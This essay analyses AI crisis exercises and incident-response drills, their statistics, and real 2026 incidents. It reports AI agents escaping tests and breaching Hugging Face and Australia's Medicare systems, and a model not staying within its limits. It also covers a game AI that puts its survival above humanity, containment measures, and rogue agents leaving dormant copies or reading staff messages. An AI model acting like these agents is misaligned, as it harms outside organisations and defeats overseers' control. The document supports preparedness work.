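*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* explains that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar safety frameworks. All three companies watch for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the frameworks help them decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. An engineer who discovers at night that an agent has left its test environment also needs a phone number and the authority to act.

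In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised exercises to prepare staff for incidents such as a theft of model weights or a decision to pause training. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the promise may have changed.

The new AI laws mainly require companies to write plans and report incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report such incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also focus on safety plans and incident reports. A company could do all of this without practising its plan, although a regulator might reasonably ask how the company knows the plan works.

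A proposal in the US Congress would require a kill switch for advanced AI. It has support from both parties and some of the industry, according to Curi, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Even a switch for a single company's systems would be of limited use if the staff on duty had never used it or did not know whether they were allowed to.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on how Chinese regulation could help prepare for AI emergencies, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals to give warning of an emergency. If a company tests once a month, the warning could come up to a month late. The tests also examine only the model, so the company would still need a drill to find out whether its staff can respond.

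### What outside researchers want developers to rehearse

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers write clear rules for escalating an incident, hold regular training exercises to check that the rules work, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The European officials in the FlowGPT exercise had a similar problem with cyberattacks. Without a threshold, a company cannot properly score its drills, because observers have no standard for judging whether staff raised the alarm too late.

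A drill could help an AI company choose a rule for when to declare an emergency. The organisers could show several engineers the same series of increasingly worrying logs, without letting them confer, and record when each would declare an emergency. If one does so after the second log and another after the ninth, the company needs a clearer rule.

The series should begin with a minor event, such as what Stix and colleagues call a "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience but is not severe or persistent enough to count as a more serious loss of control. A disaster could look like this in its first hour, and staff never practise recognising it if every drill opens with an obvious disaster.

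Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Some drills should therefore begin late in the incident, for example after the agents have been outside the company's network for a day.

### Containment is only half of the response

Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the three Intelligence Rising facilitators, has written a more detailed plan for catastrophic incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Threat neutralisation removes the danger before anyone restores those services.

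A drill that ends when engineers disconnect the servers running a rogue agent leaves out the search for dormant copies that the agent may have left on other machines. This search could take much longer than the shutdown, and if the engineers reconnect everything without finding the copies, the incident can start again.

Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, many AI agents might interact too quickly for people to supervise them. He wants automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, because they act at once and people can reset them quickly. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control. People would authorise increasingly severe measures, from isolating a few systems to shutting down networks and power supplies.

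Staff may not know whether they face an accident or a hostile AI. Agents that flood a network with requests, for example, could be malfunctioning or hiding something. An automatic circuit-breaker is a sensible first response in both cases, but the quick reset that suits an accident could release a hostile AI. The decision to reset is therefore a good subject for a drill, especially one with ambiguous evidence and a manager impatient to restore the system.

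An adversarial drill should also assume that the AI can read the company's messages, because agents that help write its software may have access to its code, documents and chat channels. One Robot Insurgency group had a similar worry about telecommunications networks. A company could test its response cheaply by barring staff from their normal channels for the first hour of a drill.

A company can isolate its own systems and practise using its own kill switches, but it would need a government to carry out Gruetzemacher's more severe measures, which include dividing up national networks and switching off critical infrastructure. A company's drill should therefore include agents reaching machines that the company does not own. Someone would then have to call the government, and the organisers could check whether that person knows whom to call and what information the government would need.

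### Timing the people as well as the alarm

OpenAI's new monitoring system should produce an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The company tested the system by replaying a recorded incident to see whether it would have been caught, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. The replay is a useful test of detection, but it cannot show how staff would have reacted to the alert.

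In an invented example, an alert arrives 30 minutes after an agent escapes. The engineer on duty opens it 10 minutes later, spends 60 minutes looking for someone with the authority to stop the training run, and then takes 5 minutes to stop it. By then the agent has been free for 105 minutes. Letting the engineer stop the run without permission would save 60 minutes, compared with 15 for an alarm that is twice as fast.

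Engineers with this power would sometimes stop an expensive run because of a false alarm, and the company would have to accept that cost. A drill lets the company's leaders compare the cost with the time saved. It would work best unannounced, since staff who expect a drill are likely to answer the phone faster than they would on an ordinary Sunday night.

### Results that stay inside the company

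No AI company appears to have published a full after-action report on one of its own exercises. Outsiders can't challenge the conclusions of OpenAI's exercises, and they don't know whether the company fixed any faults it found. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, published enough about Robot Insurgency for outsiders to challenge their conclusions.

Company employees have also taken part in exercises run by others, such as Intelligence Rising and CISA's, but these don't replace a company testing its own shutdown procedure with the people who would carry it out.

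Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full report could show attackers where a company's defences are weak. It could also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn how the company plans to contain them.

A company could still publish how many drills it held each year and of what type, how long each took from first alert to shutdown, and how many faults remained unfixed after three months. It could let an outside observer watch the drills in confidence and confirm the figures. A company that reported only successes would deserve some suspicion, because drills that never reveal a fault are probably too easy.

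## How to tell a finding from an effect of the exercise's design

Organisers of an AI crisis exercise can test whether a finding comes from the exercise's design by changing one feature, keeping the rest, and seeing whether the players behave differently. If they do, the original behaviour was at least partly a design effect. For example, a company whose shutdown drills always succeed may have well-trained staff or an easy scenario, and it could find out which by giving the same staff a harder scenario.

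Organisers of AI exercises have rarely changed one feature between runs while keeping the rest the same. Thomas Kwa's two sessions with the AI Futures Project come close. They differed in which government was worried about AI, but the AI player also drew new goals. RAND adjusted the wording of Robot Insurgency between runs to improve the discussion, so a difference between two groups could come from the players or from the new wording.

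### Wargames as experiments

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, who study nuclear weapons, proposed in *Next-generation wargames* (2018) combining digital games with the experimental methods of the social sciences, to produce data sets large enough for statistical analysis that others could repeat. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) describes the method. Organisers build two versions of a game that differ in one feature, assign players to them at random and play each version several times. To learn whether hypersonic missiles make a nuclear first strike more likely, they would give players the missiles in half the games and compare how often a first strike occurs with and without them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more aggressive players all end up in one version.

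Goldblum and Reddie argue that traditional wargames cannot support comparisons between runs, because organisers usually run a game only once, and those who run a series tend to change the game each time. They also distrust the white cell, the team that referees the game, because in the worst case it could steer the game towards an outcome that justifies a sponsor's favourite programme.

The two researchers helped build SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation in which a set of cards determines which weapons each player has. By changing the cards, they found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. SIGNAL also has an online version, which can draw on many more players than an exercise for officials, though most online players have never advised a president. Goldblum told Route Fifty that when only a few people play a few scenarios, "you may only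 get an idea of how these specific people would react" (*Can data-rich war games improve decisions?*, 2019).

Experiments of this kind are still unusual. An article in War on the Rocks reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames it reviewed lacked adequate significance tests, allowance for bias or control games.

### Eight ways in

At least eight design features of an AI exercise can affect its result. Most of the changes in the last column would add little to the cost of a session, but organisers would need to run more sessions to compare the versions.

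| Feature | How it can shape the result | A change that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of players | People who already worry about AI are more likely to accept the invitation | Give the same scenario to officials with no background in AI |
| Role descriptions | A sheet that tells a company to stay ahead invites a race | List the company's resources and leave out its goals |
| Menu of options | Players pick from what the organisers thought of | Have half the groups write down a plan before they see the menu |
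| Winning | Players do whatever scores | Let all teams win or lose together in half the games |
| Clock | In a known last turn, nobody has to live with the consequences | Keep the last turn secret in half the games |
| Guaranteed crisis | Raising the alarm is always right | Include false alarms |
| Rulings | The facilitator's beliefs decide which plans work | Have several people rule separately on the same actions |
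| Notes | Analysts find what their headings ask for | Have outsiders analyse recordings without knowing what the organisers expect |

The choice of players is the hardest of these to study because researchers can't randomly assign people to be ministers. Officials and students differ in age, experience and much else, so comparing them shows that the choice of players matters, but not why. Andrew Reddie's lecture slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on arms control, still list "elite" versus "non-elite" play among the methods that need more work. RAND's mixed Robot Insurgency groups don't help with this comparison because the published results combine them.

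Recent evidence on the other design features comes mostly from games between language models, because these are cheap to repeat. These games show how strongly a design can steer a player that follows instructions closely, but people may be harder to steer.

The wording of players' roles can affect whether a simulated crisis ends in war. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had models play the leaders of two invented countries that both wanted the same province. Each leader was either a dove, told to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, told to pursue the national interest even if that required war. War broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. The difference between 1 and 14 is far too large to be chance, but a gap at least as wide as the one between 1 and 4 would appear about a third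 of the time even if the wording had no effect. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

In a tournament of simulated nuclear crises, models' results differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the reversal. The mix of opponents also changed, although GPT-5.2's record against Claude alone went from three losses to three wins. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

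Players may take more risks when they know a game is about to end, and many AI exercises have an obvious end. If teams in Intelligence Rising deployed AI systems less often when they did not know which turn was the last, then knowing the last turn would explain part of their recklessness.

Payne's models also had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never used any of them. Adding a peaceful option therefore doesn't guarantee that players will consider it. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding anything moved a model closer to losing, since every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides. A version that rewarded both sides for avoiding nuclear war would help to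 choose between these explanations.

Most AI exercises don't include false alarms. Suppose that nine out of ten groups declare a national emergency when the facilitator describes power cuts and a suspicious AI agent, and eight out of ten also declare one when a storm caused the power cuts and the agent is harmless. The first result would then be weak evidence of good judgement, because players tend to declare emergencies in the exercise whether or not the agent is a threat. Officials who expect some alarms to be false might also ask for better evidence before they shut anything down, as they would at work.

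Before the first session, the organisers could write down the findings they expect and seal the list. If the after-action report closely matches the list, the sessions may have added little. According to another article in War on the Rocks, the gap between what designers or players expected and what happened is often the best lead for the next stage of research, which is a further reason to record expectations.

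### How much depends on the person who rules

The adjudicator decides which actions succeed, and therefore what all the players face next. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the choice of adjudicator matters by having different adjudicators rule on the same 378 actions with the same die rolls. The actions came from nine games of an exercise about AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the exercise, a player states an action's chance of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome.

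In one case, a player claimed that an action had a 60% chance of success, and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowed to use its own judgement, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

Epstein also had two models rule on everything a second time. This changed 3 to 6% of outcomes when a model could only adjust the rulebook's numbers, and 14 to 16% when it set the target itself. Checking only the total number of successes would miss such changes. A panel of four models changed 40 outcomes compared with the rulebook, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out.

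Whether the choice of adjudicator affects a conclusion depends on how many rulings lie behind it. The exercise's finding that a new generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings, and it held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. Another finding, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games the first time each adjudicator ruled. Epstein advises counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about how good the adjudicator is.

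The study used no human adjudicators, and an adjudicator who changes fewer rulings is not necessarily more accurate. Epstein also works for the project that made the exercise. But anyone can repeat the test with people. A facilitator from Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures Project could reread the actions from their own old games, with the outcomes removed, and rule on them again. If they reversed one ruling in seven, a result that depended on a single clever plan would deserve little weight.

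Random events need the same scrutiny. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because a rule that simulates accidents had raised its chosen action to the highest level. A count of outcomes would therefore include two nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, one of the most careful experiments so far, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people with national security expertise, in 48 teams, play advisers to the American president. In the scenario, an American carrier group with a new AI-controlled weapon faces many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, teams recommend rules for using the weapon. In the second, the president has used it whatever the teams advised, it has misfired, and Chinese militia members are dead or injured.

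The organisers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China reacted to the accident by escalating or by preserving the status quo. Only China's reaction had a detectable effect on what the experts chose. An ordinary exercise cannot produce this kind of result. If a team had argued for an hour about the weapon's accuracy, its notetaker might have reported accuracy as a decisive consideration, but only a comparison with other teams could show whether it changed anyone's decision.

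"No detectable effect" does not rule out a fairly large one. If the 48 teams split evenly, each side of a comparison has about 24 teams. For an action that around half the teams choose, the two sides would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test.

Earlier choices did not alter the second move, so its accident happened whatever a team had done. All teams that drew the same version therefore faced the same situation, and the researchers could compare them. But a cautious team could not prevent the accident, so the game cannot show whether caution works.

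The researchers then gave the same briefings and options to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each simulated game, a single model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

By this score, GPT-3.5 looks like the best substitute for experts, but the score gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. A difference like that matters more than several matches on minor measures. All three models chose the rule "hold fire unless fired upon" and increased defence production more often than the experts did.

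The simulated discussions also differed from human ones. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

Hogan and Brennen treated their hawkish and dovish leaders as evidence against that last result, but the two studies changed different things. Lamparth and colleagues described the players' personalities, while Hogan and Brennen told each leader what to achieve and whether war was acceptable. A model may follow a stated goal closely but ignore a character description. This suggests that in AI exercises, the goals on a role sheet need more careful testing than the biography.

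### What simulated players can show

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to hold better discussions. Payne used much newer models but had no human players to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the newest models play more like experts. He argues that such simulations need to be calibrated against human reasoning.

Research outside wargaming gives mixed evidence on how well models imitate people. *SimBench* (2025), a test built from 20 data sets on human behaviour, found that models imitate answers to opinion surveys better than choices, such as decisions about risk. Exercises consist mostly of choices. They also last several turns, and *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites evidence that models still struggle to reproduce long sequences of behaviour. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like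 Real Users?* (2026) lists studies in which simulated people were too cooperative and groups differed less from each other than real groups do.

One study on that list had a more encouraging result: a change in conditions changed the responses of real participants and their simulated copies by similar amounts. If this held for crisis exercises, a model could be wrong about how often ministers choose a shutdown but still correctly predict that a shorter deadline makes them choose it more often.

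The Taiwan Strait game gives this idea some support. Its three models and three varied features allow nine comparisons between a model's reaction and the experts', and the conclusions agree in eight. The exception is GPT-3.5, which reacted to the crew's training when the experts did not. But in five of the eight agreements, neither the model nor the experts showed a detectable effect, which is weak agreement.

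Simulated players are most useful for testing the exercise itself. *The Prompt War* (2025) gave an AI short descriptions of a possible military intervention, varied seven features and ran each description 100 times. It argues that long games between models are too complicated for anyone to isolate a single cause. An organiser could test a briefing the same way, rewriting one sentence at a time to see which changes alter the model's decision. If removing the word "rogue" makes the model stop recommending a shutdown, the organiser should test that wording on people too.

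Running a model a hundred times gives a precise estimate of its behaviour, but cannot show how closely that behaviour resembles a minister's. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), for example, models played Port of Mars, a game in which players share the upkeep of a settlement. Players with selfish traits invested just under a quarter as much in shared infrastructure as cooperative ones. The difference was in the expected direction, but the researchers could run only two of their four tests of realism because they lacked matching human data.

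Using models to decide what to test on people is also risky, because a feature that doesn't change a model's behaviour could matter a great deal to human players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* traces the moral judgement in RAND's early political games to physical play, which a text simulation leaves out. Hogan and Brennen also simulated HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, with one model playing the whole group. The simulation finished in under a minute, while people need 20 minutes or more. But a single player cannot get stuck in an argument about who is in charge, a kind of problem that tabletop exercises are good at revealing.

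### Four out of four, and none out of 43

Two results from earlier sections look especially firm. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted faster attribution, and no team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Simple arithmetic shows how much such counts can support if the runs are independent and use the same kind of players and scenario.

If a need comes up in each run with probability *p*, it comes up in all four runs with probability *p*⁴. A true rate of 47% would therefore produce four out of four about 5% of the time, which makes 47% the one-sided 95% lower bound. Similarly, an event with probability *p* per game has a (1 − *p*)⁴³ chance of never occurring in 43 games. That chance falls to about 5% at *p* = 0.07, so an event that never occurred in 43 games could still have a true rate of nearly 7%.

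| Result | What it supports about the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | At least 47% |
| 3 of 4 | At least 25% |
| 2 of 4 | At least 10%, and by the same method at most 90% |
| 0 of 43 | At most 7% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |

The third row applies to plans for communicating with the public, which came up in two Robot Insurgency runs. That count is almost no evidence of how common the concern is.

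Choosing which results to report after the runs weakens the evidence further. If players might raise any of 40 topics, and each has a 50% chance of coming up in any run, an average of 2.5 topics (40 × 0.5⁴) would come up in all four runs by chance. An after-action report that highlights whatever came up every time will include some of these chance repeats.

The runs are also not independent. Three people facilitated the 43 games, and they compared notes throughout. If one facilitator always made delay look unattractive, all of that person's games would be biased in the same direction. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *ρ* measures how alike those games are, from 0 to 1. With about 14 games each and *ρ* = 0.1, the 43 games carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the upper bound rises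 from 7% to about 15%. At *ρ* = 0.3, the equivalent is fewer than nine independent games, and the bound is close to 30%. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these games. Players who have read the same books about AI races also make the games more alike.

Counting all 43 games is generous, because the facilitators filled in a form for only 17 of them and some games may never have reached the point of deployment. If only those 17 count, the upper bound is 16% even without the correction.

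More runs can solve only some of these problems. A thousand runs of Robot Insurgency would give a very precise rate for each outcome when people like its players face that script, but they would not show what happens when the attackers are easy to identify.

A few games of each version can be enough to compare them if the effect is very large. For example, if the version made no difference, there would be a one in 70 chance that all four groups in one version would demand attribution and none of the four in the other would. Smaller effects require many more games. Organisers would need about 39 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of groups that demand attribution. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, so it could manage that.

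### The defence that exercises only raise questions

Defenders of exercises can reply that this arithmetic is irrelevant, because exercises are meant to produce questions and options. A wargame is not the best approach for a sponsor who wants a number, according to War on the Rocks. A British defence manual quoted in CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes wargames as "safe-to-fail environments" for exploring what works.

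Some results are useful even if only one group produced them. For example, only one Robot Insurgency group noticed that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that everyone planned to use, and officials can check that point no matter how many groups raised it. But running more groups makes such ideas more likely to come up. If one group in ten would think of something, there is a 34% chance that it comes up in four runs and a 95% chance in 29. Groups with different backgrounds would probably find it sooner than more groups of the same kind.

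The defence works only if the published reports stick to questions and options, and some do so more than others. RAND presents its lessons from Breakwater, the game about attacks on a rival's AI industry, as observations and hypotheses. The Robot Insurgency report gives, for most needs, the number of runs in which each came up, which lets readers judge the evidence, but it turns those needs into a list of capabilities that the government should have.

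Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising exists to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. In their abstract, they describe what happened "in this simulated environment", but in their conclusions they write, without limiting the claim to the game, that good futures "almost always require coordination" between actors with strong incentives to compete. They also came to see agreements that protect states' autonomy as often necessary for the best outcomes. Both claims may be true, but "almost always" describes a frequency, and the games can show only how often good futures required coordination for players under these rules.

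Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, accepts that games about combat near Taiwan can reveal military problems, but says analysts should be wary of reusing them to study political questions such as deterrence, which require different information. A similar problem can arise with a game built partly to raise awareness, such as Intelligence Rising, which has a deliberately fast timeline. Before using it as evidence that governments react too slowly, the designers would have to run it at a slower pace as well and see whether the governments in the game kept up.

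## How the exercises compare with the incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of companies and governments, and OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models. These events make it possible to compare what players did in exercises with what people did when the agents were real.

### Who attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and found the next day that its agents were the likely attackers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this publicly on 21 July.

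All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted faster attribution, and players wanted the government to get better at analysing attacks. But in the real incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they attributed the attack in July by talking to each other. They did so a week after the attack ended, the same interval as between the exercise's two turns. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from a conference talk by OpenAI. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

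A rule requiring developers to check their own logs and contact possible victims might therefore have saved more time than better forensic work. The rule would help only when the developer is willing to come forward, and a state behind a deliberate attack would not be willing.

Attribution can remain uncertain when nobody comes forward, as a Canadian case shows. Agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June and apparently failed. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Players in Robot Insurgency never had to act on such uncertain attribution.

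In November, outages that apparently involved no attacker disrupted banking, national security systems and more than 18,000 flights in the United States within about a week. The top US intelligence official attributed them to maintenance and technical changes, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that companies had probably caused the outages by rushing to patch software flaws, which AI now makes easier to find. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects more trouble as businesses struggle to upgrade ageing systems.

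Robot Insurgency offered its players China, terrorists or a rogue AI as suspects, and all three would have been wrong in this case. RAND's Cyber Surprise came closer to the apparent cause because it opens with an AI repairing software, but cyberattacks cause the disruption in that exercise. If the repairs themselves caused the outages, players would have a reason to ask whether anyone had attacked at all.

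### Ninety-two days in Australia

The European officials who played the FlowGPT scenario had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about its model. Australian officials depended on OpenAI even to learn that something had happened.

During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. On 18 June in California (19 June in Australia), the agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. The government has found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

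| Date in Australia | Who had learned of the breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody yet: OpenAI's email arrived in a public inbox | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 84 |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency | 88 |
| 17 September | Advisers to the minister responsible | 90 |
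| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach might not have become known without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts first. It now promises to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

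Immediate notice would have removed 29 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the longest delay, the first 54 days, because OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed old test and training runs. A legal duty to report within a day of discovery would not shorten that delay either. To shorten it, developers would have to watch their agents more closely during tests.

The government's handling of the incident took up the last nine days. Most cabinet exercises leave out this stage because they begin with ministers already in the room. Services Australia first had to find the email, which took almost 36 hours, and then confirm that the flaw was real. It rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating was reasonable given what the agent had accessed, but it gave nobody much reason to hurry. On 19 September someone in the minister's office suggested telling the AI Safety Institute early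 the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

This fits the European players' request for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. A threshold based only on harm would probably not have helped, though, because the harm was small. The case was important because a foreign company's agent had entered a government system without anyone intending it. Any government could test its own arrangements by sending a realistic notice to a public security inbox at night and timing how long it takes to reach a minister.

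OpenAI also set the limits of the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's own technical report, that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Any that appeared before 7 July fell outside the review period.

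Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

### Pauses measured in days

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, whereas OpenAI stopped three times in two months.

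- In August it paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" level for hacking ability.
- In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
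- On 28 September it put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

The third decision most resembles the one in the game, but only loosely. A team in Intelligence Rising that holds back its final system may let a rival win, and the game may end before the team gets another chance. OpenAI had already begun to release an earlier version of Astra and could release the new one later. A company can also use a model in its own research without releasing it, and *AI 2027* locates much of the danger in that internal use.

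In the earlier example with invented odds, a team should wait only if it values a rival's safe victory at more than 70% of its own. A company that releases one model a few months late gives up far less than 30% of what it hopes to gain, so it can easily wait even if it would race at the end.

OpenAI also had better evidence of danger than the players did, because it had seen its agents break out and had test results for the model in question. A team in the game usually knows only that its system might be unsafe, and learns whether it is from a dice roll after deployment. More teams might choose to wait if facilitators showed them a failed safety test before asking.

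The two training pauses are closer to the early pauses in some games of Intelligence Rising, which the designers thought might be less realistic. That judgement now looks too harsh, since a leading company stopped on its own without a treaty. But the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly 3% of a two-year turn, so a facilitator would hardly have noticed them. A real company could pause like this every year and still race like the teams in the game.

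Besides pausing work, OpenAI shifted computing power toward making models behave as intended. According to Kwon, this effort used a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power by October, a substantial increase. Teams in Intelligence Rising face a similar choice when they divide their talent. Few real companies publish enough for outsiders to track how they reallocate resources after an incident.

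The best games had strict verification, which OpenAI's pauses lacked. The company decided when to stop and restart. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

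### Talks with China before the attack

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a channel to China, and one now exists, at least on paper. In their September agreement, the United States and China also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The United States and China began discussing an emergency channel for AI without a disaster to prompt them. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces the idea to talks in California in 2023. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls. By May 2026 officials were discussing a channel again because Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had alarmed both governments.

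RAND's designers had expected American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly in response to incidents. These talks are a partial counterexample, because a model's abilities prompted their revival two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The agreement came after the attack, which may have contributed to it.

The November summit is also relevant to the players' belief that the United States could not confront China and cooperate with it at the same time. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the two presidents met days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and that the Chinese government's account still promised greater cooperation on AI. Export controls are far less confrontational than mobilising for war, so the players could still be right about that case.

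On 20 November President Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could make an alert easier to understand, but Robot Insurgency players wanted the two countries to go much further and lock down networks together within days.

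### What the exercises missed

The incidents of 2026 differed from the main scenarios in several ways:

- They often began in a company's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to an unreleased research model that was running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations. Robot Insurgency opens with damage across the United States, and FlowGPT is a product that criminals misuse. The AI Futures Project came closer, since its exercise is about AI that a company uses internally.
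- The agents had narrow aims. They were looking for answers to a test, and a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Robot Insurgency's agents do enormous damage for unknown reasons, and the AI in Adler's AI Futures session would put its own survival above humanity's interests.
- The known harm was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal data sets and several credentials. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Robot Insurgency begins with 26 people dead.
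- There were many incidents at once. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it was searching about 50 petabytes of records for more. Players had one crisis to deal with and did not have to decide which of a hundred notices to read first.
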